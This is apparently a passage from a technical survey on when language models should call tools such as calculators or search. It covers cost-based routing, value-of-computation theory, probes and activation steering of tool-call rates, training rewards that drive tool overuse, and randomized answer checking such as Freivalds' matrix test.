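| 20 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 6,400 | 3.60 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 11,800 | 0 |

The last column compares the router with the cheaper of the two fixed policies. At c = 5, for example, the router saves 2,650 over calling every time, so it isn't worth using if running it costs more than 2.65 per problem.

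A free router and a policy of calling the tool every time both call it on the same 270 problems, so they differ only on the other 730. On those, the router saves 730 calls at price c but makes ten errors, each costing L. It breaks even when c = L × 10/730, which is L times its error rate on those problems. Below that price, calling every time is better, and the system doesn't have to judge when it needs the tool. If a wrong invoice costs 100 euros, a calculator call would have to cost more than 1.37 euros for this router to be worth having.

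A weaker signal raises the break-even value of c. The router with an AUROC of 0.75, which needed about 655 calls to keep its misses down to ten, breaks even with calling every time at about c = 2.90. At c = 5, it is worth only about 0.7 per problem.

These figures hold only if the tool route is perfect. If required calls turn right answers into wrong ones, as they did for the Mistral model on word problems, calling every time does far more harm than the expense of the calls alone.

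### The value of a computation

Running a router is itself a computation, and *metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to perform. It treats each computation as an action that uses resources and may improve the final decision. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a standard measure of a computation's worth, the value of computation (VOC). *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines VOC as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computations performed. When no computation has a positive VOC, it is best to stop and act.

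A simpler version assumes that the next computation will be the last:

VOC₁ = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − k.

Here b is the current belief, b′ is the belief after the computation, U is the expected value of the best action given a belief, and k is the cost of the computation.

In the example with c = 5, calling the tool gives a loss of 5 and answering alone gives an average loss of 10, so U(b) = −5. The router recommends a call 27% of the time, for a loss of 5. Otherwise the model answers alone, for an average loss of 1.37. So E[U(b′)] = −(0.27 × 5 + 0.73 × 1.37) = −2.35, and VOC₁ = 2.65 − k, as in the table.

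At c = 1, answering alone still loses 1.37 on average when the router classifies a problem as safe, so it is better to call the tool. Since the router's result can't change the decision, it has no value, and VOC₁ = −k.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define a related measure, the expected value of computation. Let v describe the quality of the current result, r the resources used so far, and u(v, r) the overall utility. Increasing the resources to r′ is worth

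EVC(r′) = Σ u(v′, r′) p(v′ | r′) − u(v, r),

where the sum covers every result v′ that the extra computation might produce. Because one utility function covers both the result and the resources, the cost of time can depend on the situation. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care has trouble breathing, and a program must either recommend a ventilator now or keep calculating the probability of respiratory failure. They assume that delay harms her only if her lungs really are failing, so the cost of thinking depends on the very fact that the program is trying to establish.

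Horvitz and colleagues also define the value of *perfect* computation, which is what an instant, complete calculation would be worth. In the routing example with c = 5, perfect prediction would cut the average cost per problem from 5 to 0.5, because the system would call the tool only on the 100 problems that need it. A router can therefore be worth at most 4.5 per problem.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, a paper first published in 2012, extend this to a series of computations. In their *metalevel decision process*, a state is the list of results so far. At each state the agent either pays k for another computation or stops and takes the action that looks best. The value of a policy is

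E[maxᵢ μᵢ − kN],

where μᵢ is the expected utility of action i when the agent stops and N is the number of computations it has performed. They prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by k. If each test of a problem cost 0.5, the best policy in the routing example would run at most nine per problem on average. It could run more on a particular problem if the evidence kept balancing out.

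Hay and colleagues also show that a rule based on VOC₁ tends to stop too early. VOC₁ leaves out the value a first test has in making a second one useful. At c = 1, one report from the router can't change the decision, but two might. Suppose a second test has the same accuracy as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 730 problems that pass the first test, 577 also pass the second, and the model gets only one of these wrong. Letting it answer all 577 saves 577 in calls and loses 100 on the error, a net gain of 477. This requires 1,730 tests, so testing is worthwhile if each test costs less than about 0.28.

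Calculating the VOC exactly usually takes too much computation, but a system can learn to approximate it. Callaway and colleagues built one that estimated the VOC from the one-step value, the value of perfect information and the penalty for computing, and learned how much weight to give each. In their test, an agent could make up to 29 observations before predicting yes or no. The learned policy scored at most 5.19% below the best possible policy. It scored 20.3% above the one-step rule on average when more than one observation was worth making.

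### Choosing how to choose

A system that estimates the value of each computation spends effort on the estimates. It could first decide whether an estimate is worth making, but that takes effort too, and so on without end. This regress differs from the circularity argument, which concerns the information a router needs rather than the effort it spends.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines someone choosing between $100 and a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person knows this rule but not what the prize is worth. They could try to compute it, but may not know whether their calculator can do the job. They could buy a book of algorithms, but may not know whether it would help. Each way of resolving the uncertainty adds an option that is itself uncertain.

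Lipman proves that this expansion has a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving uncertainty about the options in it. The proof assumes a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. Reaching the fixed point may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of steps, but the theorist takes them, not the person choosing. Once every option is included, the theorist can consistently assume that the person chooses whichever seems best.

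So a theory can describe limited reasoners as choosing optimally without contradicting itself. But this helps little in building a router because, as Lipman acknowledges, the proof doesn't show how to construct the set of options, and the option that seems best may be very bad.

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, offers a more practical reply. He traces the regress to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that if acting intelligently required reflecting on how to act, then reflecting intelligently would require reflecting on how to reflect. Icard suggests that an agent can avoid the regress with a simple monitor that decides, before each step of deliberation, whether to think or to act. The monitor works like a reflex, responding to a few easily computed cues, such as how much is at stake, without deliberating about its own decision.

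SATzilla similarly uses a fast first classifier to decide whether a formula's features are worth computing. A router for multiplication could send very long products straight to the calculator, let the model answer very short ones, and use a signal that takes more compute only for those in between.

Icard leaves tests of his proposal for later, but he describes earlier programs that benefited from estimates that took little computation. For the board game Othello, Russell and Wefald grouped computations by easily detected features and learned from experience how useful each group was. Their search program was thirteen times as efficient as the standard method.

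A monitor that takes little compute explains how deliberation can stop, but not why stopping is rational. Han-Ti Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* treats why stopping is rational as the central question, since in daily life everyone stops after finitely many steps.

### How hard the exact calculation is

Metareasoning can be very hard even without a regress. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) prove that three metareasoning tasks are each at least NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a task in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

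In one task, an agent divides limited computing time among several problems. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company that has to improve its delivery routes in three cities before 5 a.m. The company can predict exactly how much each hour of computing will save in each city. With five hours, the best plan saves 2.5, for instance by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. With six hours, the best plan changes completely, using all six on the third city to save 4.

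The proof shows that any method for this task could also solve the knapsack problem, which asks which items to pack for the greatest value within a weight limit. Choosing which options to investigate before picking one is NP-hard even when the agent can test each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The remaining task, choosing a few tests to find out which state the world is in, is PSPACE-hard in general, which researchers believe is harder still.

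These are worst-case results, and basic routing avoids them. Under the cost rule, each problem can be decided separately. If the budget is fixed and every call uses the same amount of it, the calls go to the problems with the largest expected gains. The knapsack problem arises when the budget is fixed and calls use different amounts, as with a solver that takes a second on one formula and an hour on another.

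Dividing time among problems is also easy when each additional hour on a problem helps less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm note that many algorithms don't behave this way, because they start with a setup phase that produces no improvement. A proof search is an extreme case, since it may produce nothing useful until it succeeds.

### Judging the program instead of the decision

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), respond to these difficulties by changing what has to be optimal. Requiring the best deliberation for every decision ignores the cost of finding it, which can exceed the cost of the decision itself. They instead ask which program does best overall on a given machine. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program is

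l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over all the programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running l in the environments E. Time spent deliberating counts against a program because it delays what the program does.

Russell and Subramanian consider simple agents that face one separate problem after another and lose a fixed amount of value per unit of time. They prove that the best program for these agents runs a single decision procedure, the one with the highest quality minus the value lost while it runs. The table above makes the same kind of comparison between answering alone, calling the tool every time, and using the router.

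Under this standard, a router can be good even if it sometimes leaves a problem to a model that answers it incorrectly. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes a similar approach in philosophy, where an action counts as rational if the deliberation behind it was rational.

This stops the regress at run time, because the program doesn't need to contain a justification for its deliberation. But it leaves part of the problem to the designer, who must set the penalties, estimate which problems will arrive and decide how long to look for a better program. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's and don't require it to appear in the program. They also admit that they can't identify the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory.

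The designer can stop looking before finding the best program. At c = 5, the router saves 2.65 per problem, and perfect prediction would save 4.5. If the designer expects 100,000 problems, further work on the router can save at most another (4.5 − 2.65) × 100,000 = 185,000. Planning that work, or planning the planning, can't raise this limit. The designer can calculate the limit from the two costs and the results on practice problems.

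The assumption about which problems will arrive is harder to avoid. In the harder batch described earlier, the model would get 500 of 1,000 problems wrong, and the same router makes 550 calls and has 50 misses. At c = 5, the calls cost 2,750 and the misses 5,000, for a total of 7,750, while calling every time still costs 5,000. With a perfect tool, the cost of calling every time doesn't depend on the mix of problems, so it is the safer policy when the designer doesn't know what mix to expect.

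### Teaching language models to weigh the cost

Language models don't reliably make these trade-offs without special training. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes work by Fan and colleagues in which reasoning models had to divide a token budget among several questions. The models responded only weakly to how many points each question was worth. If the same holds for tool calls, telling a model that an error would be serious may not make it call the tool often enough.

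De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation to train models in 2024. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, give the reward they used for a chain of reasoning z on a question x with the right answer y:

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × l(z).

Here π is the probability that the model gives the right answer, l(z) is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.001 and the logarithm is natural, reasoning that raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 90% is worth up to 588 tokens, but going from 97% to 99% is worth only 20. The trained models wrote longer reasoning for harder problems. The method needs the right answers only during training, to calculate the reward.

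Other researchers have trained models to decide, before starting a problem, how much effort it deserves. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, treat a token budget shared among several problems as a version of the knapsack problem. They first train a model to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and whether to attempt it. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to allocate the budget well across the whole series.

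*MetaCtrl* (2026) gives the decision to a separate controller, on the grounds that the value of further reasoning changes as the work proceeds. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) also makes choosing what to do next an explicit part of an agent. The agent did better in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. Its judgments of its own work were also more reliable than the confidence of the models doing the work. But it used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work rather than choosing it better.

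## Making the model act on the signal

A signal that a model needs a tool is useful only if it changes whether the system calls the tool. Separate routing software can call the tool when the signal crosses a threshold. But many models write their own tool calls, and a developer has to influence those calls through the prompt, the model's activations or further training.

### Asking for fewer calls

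Sun and colleagues tested how well prompts do this with When2Tool, a benchmark they built. Its 18 environments cover calculation, factual recall and long procedures, such as working out what a program prints. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks, with 2,700 test tasks in total. They tested six open models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Llama-3.3-70B. The results below are for the 2,250 tasks that don't require a chain of tool calls.

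The models called tools freely when the prompt didn't say how often to use them. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of them without a tool. When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked the models to use them sparingly, most made fewer calls, but they also dropped calls they needed. Qwen3-14B went from 2,211 calls to 1,020, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. Averaged over the six models, each avoided call reduced accuracy nearly three times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

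The researchers also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. For Qwen3-14B, this more than halved the accuracy lost per tool call avoided on easy tasks. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then almost never produced a valid call.

### Starting the reply for the model

The probes that predicted tool need with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 came from this study. They use the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and training one takes 900 labelled tasks and a few seconds. Sun and colleagues used a probe's output to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the estimated need is below a threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins by stating that a tool is needed. The model then continues from that sentence but can still contradict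 it.

With a threshold of 0.5, this reduced calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Raising the threshold reduces calls further. At 0.7, Qwen3-14B made 907 calls and got 85.8% of tasks right, which is fewer calls and 8.5 points higher accuracy than with the "sparing use" prompt.

The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. At the 0.5 threshold, Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8. Both often did not act on the opening sentence. Starting the reply in the required format could force a direct answer or a tool call, but it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy to 56% at the same threshold.

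The choice of signal also affects accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, the researchers kept the opening sentences but replaced the probe with other signals. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for asking the model whether it could solve the task alone and 85.6% for using the probability that its reply would start with a tool call.

The signal was weaker on six existing sets of questions that call for web search. Probes trained on When2Tool had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80, and probes trained on the questions themselves had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, searches fell from 802 to 404 and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, searches fell by 6% and accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0%. The search and accuracy figures are optimistic because the researchers report the best threshold for each set after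 seeing the results.

### Need and action in the same model

For each problem, Cheng and colleagues compared whether the model needed the tool with whether it called it. Besides the 4,000 arithmetic problems, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. For these questions, the tool was web search. The table gives each kind of wrong decision as a percentage of all problems.

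| Model | Arithmetic: misses | Arithmetic: unneeded calls | Factual: misses | Factual: unneeded calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

In total, the models made the wrong decision on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but underused search, with a miss rate of 24% on arithmetic and 68% on factual questions. Qwen3-4B's more common error was missing needed calls on arithmetic and making unneeded ones on factual questions. A single instruction to call tools more or less often therefore can't correct either model.

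To find where the errors arise, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a problem needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both worked well on arithmetic. For individual problems, they then compared whether the tool was needed, what the first probe predicted, and whether the model called the tool. The model made most of its wrong decisions on problems that the first probe had classified correctly. Many occurred where that probe was nearly certain, so uncertainty about whether the problem needed the tool doesn't explain them.

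Each probe's prediction changes fastest along one direction in the space of activations. If the model based its action on the need signal, the two probes' directions would probably be similar. In the last layers, at the position where the model chooses its first word, they were almost at right angles. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles too.

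An intervention on held-out problems gives better evidence. The researchers forced a call whenever the need probe predicted that the model needed the tool, and blocked calls otherwise. This reduced wrong decisions by 35% to 77%. The table shows the percentage of wrong decisions. It also includes a policy of never calling the tool, whose percentage is calculated from the full sets of problems.

| Model and problems | Model decides | Never call | Probe decides |
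|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42 | 14 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 38 | 41 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 29 | 28 | 16 |

The wrong decisions in the last column are the probe's. On arithmetic, the probe makes far fewer than the model did by itself, so the activations contained much better information about when to call the calculator than the model used. The largest reduction is 77%, for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, but taking the calculator away would have achieved most of it. The result for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic is stronger, because neither fixed policy comes close to the probe there. All these figures count a miss and an unneeded call as equally bad, which the cost rule usually doesn't.

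### Why factual questions are harder

On factual questions the probe is wrong 16% to 20% of the time, so the signal accounts for more of the problem. Cheng and colleagues also trained probes at many points in Llama-3.1-70B and measured each probe's correlation with actual need, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On arithmetic, 86% of the probes reached a correlation of 0.4, but on factual questions only 40% did.

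The researchers attribute this to the wording of the problems, which predicts difficulty well in arithmetic but poorly for factual questions. The choice of questions probably contributes too, because a question about a popular misconception uses familiar terms, and a probe that picks up familiarity will tend to predict success where the model repeats the misconception. The factual probes were also trained on only about 570 questions, compared with 2,800 problems for the arithmetic probes.

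### Whether the model "knows"

Sun and colleagues describe their models as already knowing when they need tools, and Cheng and colleagues write of a gap between knowing and doing. One objection is that a probe shows only that the information can be extracted from the activations. The activations also contain the length of the numbers in the problem, and a probe could predict the need for a tool from that alone. Even an embedding model's output can predict a language model's success in mathematics, as the comparison with outside predictors showed.

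Sun and colleagues partly tested this explanation. They trained a second probe to tell only easy tasks from hard ones and used it in the same way. At a threshold of 0.7, it gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, while the need probe gave 84.8% with 0.456. Labels specific to the model therefore helped a little, but they acknowledge that the need probe may still rely on visible difficulty.

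*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection more support. It studied two simpler mistakes: calling a tool when none applies and failing to call one the task requires. A classifier needed only one or two neurons to detect missed calls. But when the sets of neurons were large, random ones detected the mistakes almost as well as chosen ones. Changing the neurons the classifier relied on also affected the model's behaviour no more than changing control neurons did. So a signal can be easy to read even if the model doesn't use it.

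The models also show little sign of being able to say when they need a tool. When Cheng and colleagues asked them for a yes or no on whether a tool was necessary, their answers on arithmetic had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.23 with actual need. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every factual question. On arithmetic, the models mostly acted on the answers they had just given, so they can follow a stated judgment even though that judgment is poor.

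A developer with access to the activations can use a probe to route problems however the dispute over the word "know" is resolved. The dispute matters more when the problems change, because a probe that measures the length of the numbers will fail on a new kind of problem that is hard for another reason.

### What sets the tendency to call

If the need signal doesn't determine whether a model calls a tool, a single verb in the request can, as Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept 500 pairs in which Qwen3-8B called a tool for the first version and replied in text to the second. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions across 300 of the pairs and called the result the tool-call vector. Adding this vector to the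 activations for held-out "discuss" requests made the model call the tool every time, and subtracting it from those for "write" requests stopped the calls.

The researchers had selected pairs that showed the contrast, so they also tested the vector in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Adding the vector produced tool calls on 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it suppressed 37% of calls.

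They traced the default to the part of the prompt that explains how to format a tool call. With neutral wording, Qwen3-8B's average probability of calling was 0.85. Removing the formatting instructions nearly eliminated calls, while a verb such as "discuss" reduced the probability to 0.004. The instructions thus make the model likely to call, and certain wordings suppress this. Neither effect depends on whether the model could do the task alone, which may help explain why its calls can fail to match its need for the tool.

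Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*, describe a similar default as a fixed offset. They studied six small models on the When2Call benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B made a call in 96% of cases that required one, but held back in only 38% of cases where it should have. The researchers identified groups of internal features associated with calling and with not calling, and defined a margin m as the average activation of the first group minus that of the second. They then fitted

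P(call) = σ(βm + β₀),

where σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. If only the balance of features mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would be undecided at m = 0. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability of a call at m = 0 was 0.89, and the model was undecided only at m = −0.53.

The size of the offset depends on how the researchers chose the features, because equal activation in two groups of features isn't necessarily equal evidence. But the offset favoured calls in 34 of 36 variations of the method. Shifting the activations to cancel it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 38% to 55% on cases that required no call and lowered it from 96% to 92% on cases that required one. The shift didn't help either Gemma model overall.

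In most of the cases where these models shouldn't have called a tool, the request lacked a detail or no tool was suitable. The offset therefore doesn't explain why a model calls a tool for problems it can solve alone. A general bias towards calling also can't explain why the Llama models didn't use the calculator on most of the arithmetic problems that needed it.

### Turning the tendency up or down

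In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found comparable directions in five open models. Adding more or less of the direction moved the call rate from near zero to over 80% in every model. On questions about obscure people and things, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29% without searching to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. The model made most of the added calls on questions it couldn't answer from memory.

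But the accuracy test used the least popular tenth of the questions in its source, and a small model should look up nearly all of those. The model also made more than one search per question, which is about as many as if it searched every time. Adding the same amount of the direction to every problem changes how readily the model calls the tool in general, so it can't replace a signal of which problems need the tool.

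Ke and colleagues steered the model only when a detector predicted a mistake. Across six models, the rate of tool calls when no tool applied fell from 13.1% to 2.6%. The share of correct calls when the task required one rose from 68.9% to 83.1%.

Such gains may not last through a whole conversation. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu et al., 2026) tested several steering methods on agents that must call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, one method scored slightly higher than prompting on the first decision (42.0% against 40.5%) but much lower on the follow-up (16.3% against 24.5%). Prompting did better than every steering method on the follow-up in all three models tested.

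### Rewards that count only the final answer

Training can also create the tendency to call tools. Developers often train models to use tools by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, calls carry no penalty, so under the cost rule a call is justified even if it raises the chance of a right answer by only one in ten thousand. Zeng and colleagues make this argument and support it with training runs. As Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems with such a reward, its average number of calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

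Training then continued with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.05 for each tool call in a correct solution. If one call would guarantee the right answer, making it earns 0.95, while answering alone earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the model's chance of being right without the tool. The call is better when p is below 0.975, so the penalty discourages only calls that would add very little.

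On three sets of test problems, the new reward reduced the 7B model's calls from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, while its average accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.8%. The 32B model's calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 per problem without lowering its average accuracy. Since the comparison changed only the reward scheme, it is good evidence that rewarding final answers alone caused much of the overuse in these models.

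Zeng and colleagues also used preference training, in which a model saw pairs of solutions to the same problem, one with few tool calls and one with many, and learned to prefer the one with few. Calls fell by 23% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for ReTool-32B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning with tools. Accuracy rose by 1 and 3 points, respectively.

### Training a model to be selective

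A penalty per call treats helpful and useless calls alike. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, instead estimate what each step contributed. Their method, competence-aware reinforcement learning (CARL), divides a solution into segments that write a tool call, extract information from the result or give the final answer. A second component, the critic, estimates the chance V of a right final answer at each boundary between segments. The credit for a segment is

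V(after) − V(before),

except that the last segment's credit is R − V(before), where R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not.

Suppose V is 0.3 at the start. A good search raises it to 0.7, the model then extracts the wrong fact and V falls to 0.2, and the final answer is wrong. The credits are +0.4 for the search, −0.5 for the extraction and −0.2 for the final answer. They add up to −0.3, which is the result (0) minus the original estimate (0.3), but the search still gets positive credit. A search on a question the model can already answer leaves V about the same, so it gets almost no credit. A method that gives every step the same credit would reinforce the unnecessary search whenever the final answer was right.

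The critic learns from the model's own attempts, with and without tools, and needs the right answers only to grade those attempts. Its estimate at the start of a question had an AUROC of 0.93 for separating questions the 7B model could answer alone from those it couldn't. On three sets of search questions, CARL beat the best competing reinforcement learning method by 6.7 points of accuracy with the 7B model and 9.6 points with a 3B model. On questions it could answer alone, the 7B model trained with CARL used tools 53% less than the competing model and was 9.8 points more accurate.

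"Could answer alone" is a lenient label, because the model needs only one right answer in five attempts. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time has a 67% chance of qualifying. CARL may therefore have avoided calling the tool on some questions that needed it under the stricter all-ten rule.

Two methods from 2025 use other training data. *SMART*, by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, trains models on solutions that explain at each step why a tool is or isn't necessary. The trained models used tools 24% less and performed more than 37% better. Hongshen Xu and colleagues, in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, train a model to call a tool only when its confidence is low. According to Sun and colleagues, this removed about half the calls on arithmetic and factual questions, but the tools in the test simply returned the right answer, so the result doesn't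 account for mistakes in writing the tool's input.

Training a model to imitate good tool-use decisions may not be enough. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples, with direct answers for the tasks it could solve alone and tool calls for the rest. Accuracy improved slightly, but tool calls rose from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. They caution that a better training objective might succeed.

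### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest model had 120 billion. Reading or changing activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outside researchers. The public evidence about these companies' models concerns how the models behave.

Zeng and colleagues gave several commercial and large open models a Python interpreter and school-level word problems. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it without the tool in at least four of eight attempts. The table shows the average number of tool calls per problem.

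| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

How often a model called the tool depended far more on which model it was than on whether it needed help. Claude Haiku 4.5 even made fewer calls on the problems it found hard. On easy problems, Gemini's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when it had the tool. Part of that drop could be chance, because the researchers selected those problems for good results without the tool.

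Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on questions about people, places and other entities. Using perfect hindsight to decide when to search would have raised its score from 0.85 to 0.94, with searches in 39% of cases. When the model could choose, it searched in 32% of cases and still scored 0.85. It searched about as often as it should have, but its choice of cases brought no measurable benefit.

These results show that some leading models released before GPT-6.2 Astra also made poor routing decisions. They don't establish whether those models' activations contain a better signal. The answer may differ from that for small models, because leading models usually reason before they act. When Ke and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason first, the most informative place to read the signal moved from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. If a router waits until then, the model has already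 done much of the computation for its own attempt.

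## Checking answers instead of predicting failure

A system can also let the model answer every problem, check the answers with a program, and send the tool only the problems whose answers fail the check, so it doesn't need to predict failure.

Suppose the check passes every right answer and rejects every wrong one. On the 1,000 problems from the earlier example, the system then calls the tool for exactly the 100 that the model gets wrong, so it has no misses and makes no unneeded calls. Let m be the cost of the model's attempt, k the cost of the check, c the cost of a call, and p the share of problems the model gets right. The average cost per problem is m + k + (1 − p) × c. Calling the tool every time costs c, so answering and checking is cheaper when

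m + k < p × c.

With p = 0.9 and c = 5, the attempt and the check together can cost up to 4.5. In the harder batch, where p is 0.5, that limit falls to 2.5. The system still has no misses on that batch, while the router's misses rose from 10 to 50. If the check and the tool are both perfect, a change in the mix of problems can raise the system's cost but can't reduce its accuracy.

A program can check a model's answer even if the model can't detect its own errors and the program couldn't solve the problem itself. Checking answers is the clearest response to the circularity argument, but it works only where answers are easier to check than to find.

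### Freivalds' test for matrix products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices that each have n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications by the standard method, or a billion when n is 1,000. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, describe a much quicker way to check a product, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To test whether C is the product of A and B:

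1. Choose a list r of n numbers at random, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they agree, repeat with a new r.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model's answer, C, has 40 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), while Cr is (22, 40), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the test misses the error. The test catches this error whenever the second number in r is 1, which happens half the time.

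Any other error is at least as easy to catch. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in column j. The entry of Dr in the same row equals d × rⱼ plus terms that depend on the other numbers in r. Whatever those terms add up to, the totals for rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 differ by d, so at most one of them can be zero. Each trial therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

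Each trial multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications. When n is 1,000, 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the work of recomputing the product. When n is 10,000, they take 0.6%.

The one-in-a-million figure depends only on the random choice of r, so it holds for every pair of matrices and every kind of mistake. A router's error rate, by contrast, is an average over the problems it receives. But the guarantee requires choosing r after the model answers, because someone who knew r in advance could write a wrong C that passes.

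Random choice also improves the remainder test for ordinary multiplication. Dividing by 9 always misses the same errors, such as 10504 for 127 × 82. McConnell and colleagues instead choose the divisor at random from a range of prime numbers. By their bound, if all the numbers have at most 308 digits, a test using a random prime below 2⁵³ (at most 16 digits) misses a wrong product with probability below one in a million.

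### Checkers for any program

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such tests. Their checker receives a problem and the answer that some program P gave to it, and it may also run P on other problems. It has to meet two conditions, each with a chance of failure that the user can make as small as they like:

- If P is right on every problem, the checker accepts the answer.
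- If P's answer to this problem is wrong, the checker rejects it.

If P is right on this problem but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject its answer. The first condition therefore guarantees little for a language model, which will be wrong on some problems. The checker may reject some of the model's right answers and cause unneeded tool calls. The second condition prevents misses, and it holds however bad the model is.

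One of Blum and Kannan's checkers shows why running P again can help. Two networks match if relabelling the nodes of one produces the other. Suppose P answers that networks G and H don't match. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, relabels the chosen network at random, and runs P to see whether the result matches G. If P is reliable, it reports a match exactly when the coin chose G. But if G and H do match, the relabelled network is equally likely to have come from either, so P's reply disagrees with the coin half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance of missing a wrong answer is below one in a million, even though the checker has no method of its own for deciding whether two networks match.

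### Certificates

Checking is often easier when a program supplies a certificate along with its answer. For example, a program might claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, and give the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 as the certificate. Division confirms that 6 divides both numbers. The equation shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides both 30 and 84 must also divide 6.

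McConnell and colleagues argue that for complex tasks only programs that supply certificates are satisfactory, because even established software makes mistakes. For example, version 4.2 of Mathematica, a widely used mathematics program, returned 2 as the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2. Substituting 2 into x = 1 shows that the answer is wrong.

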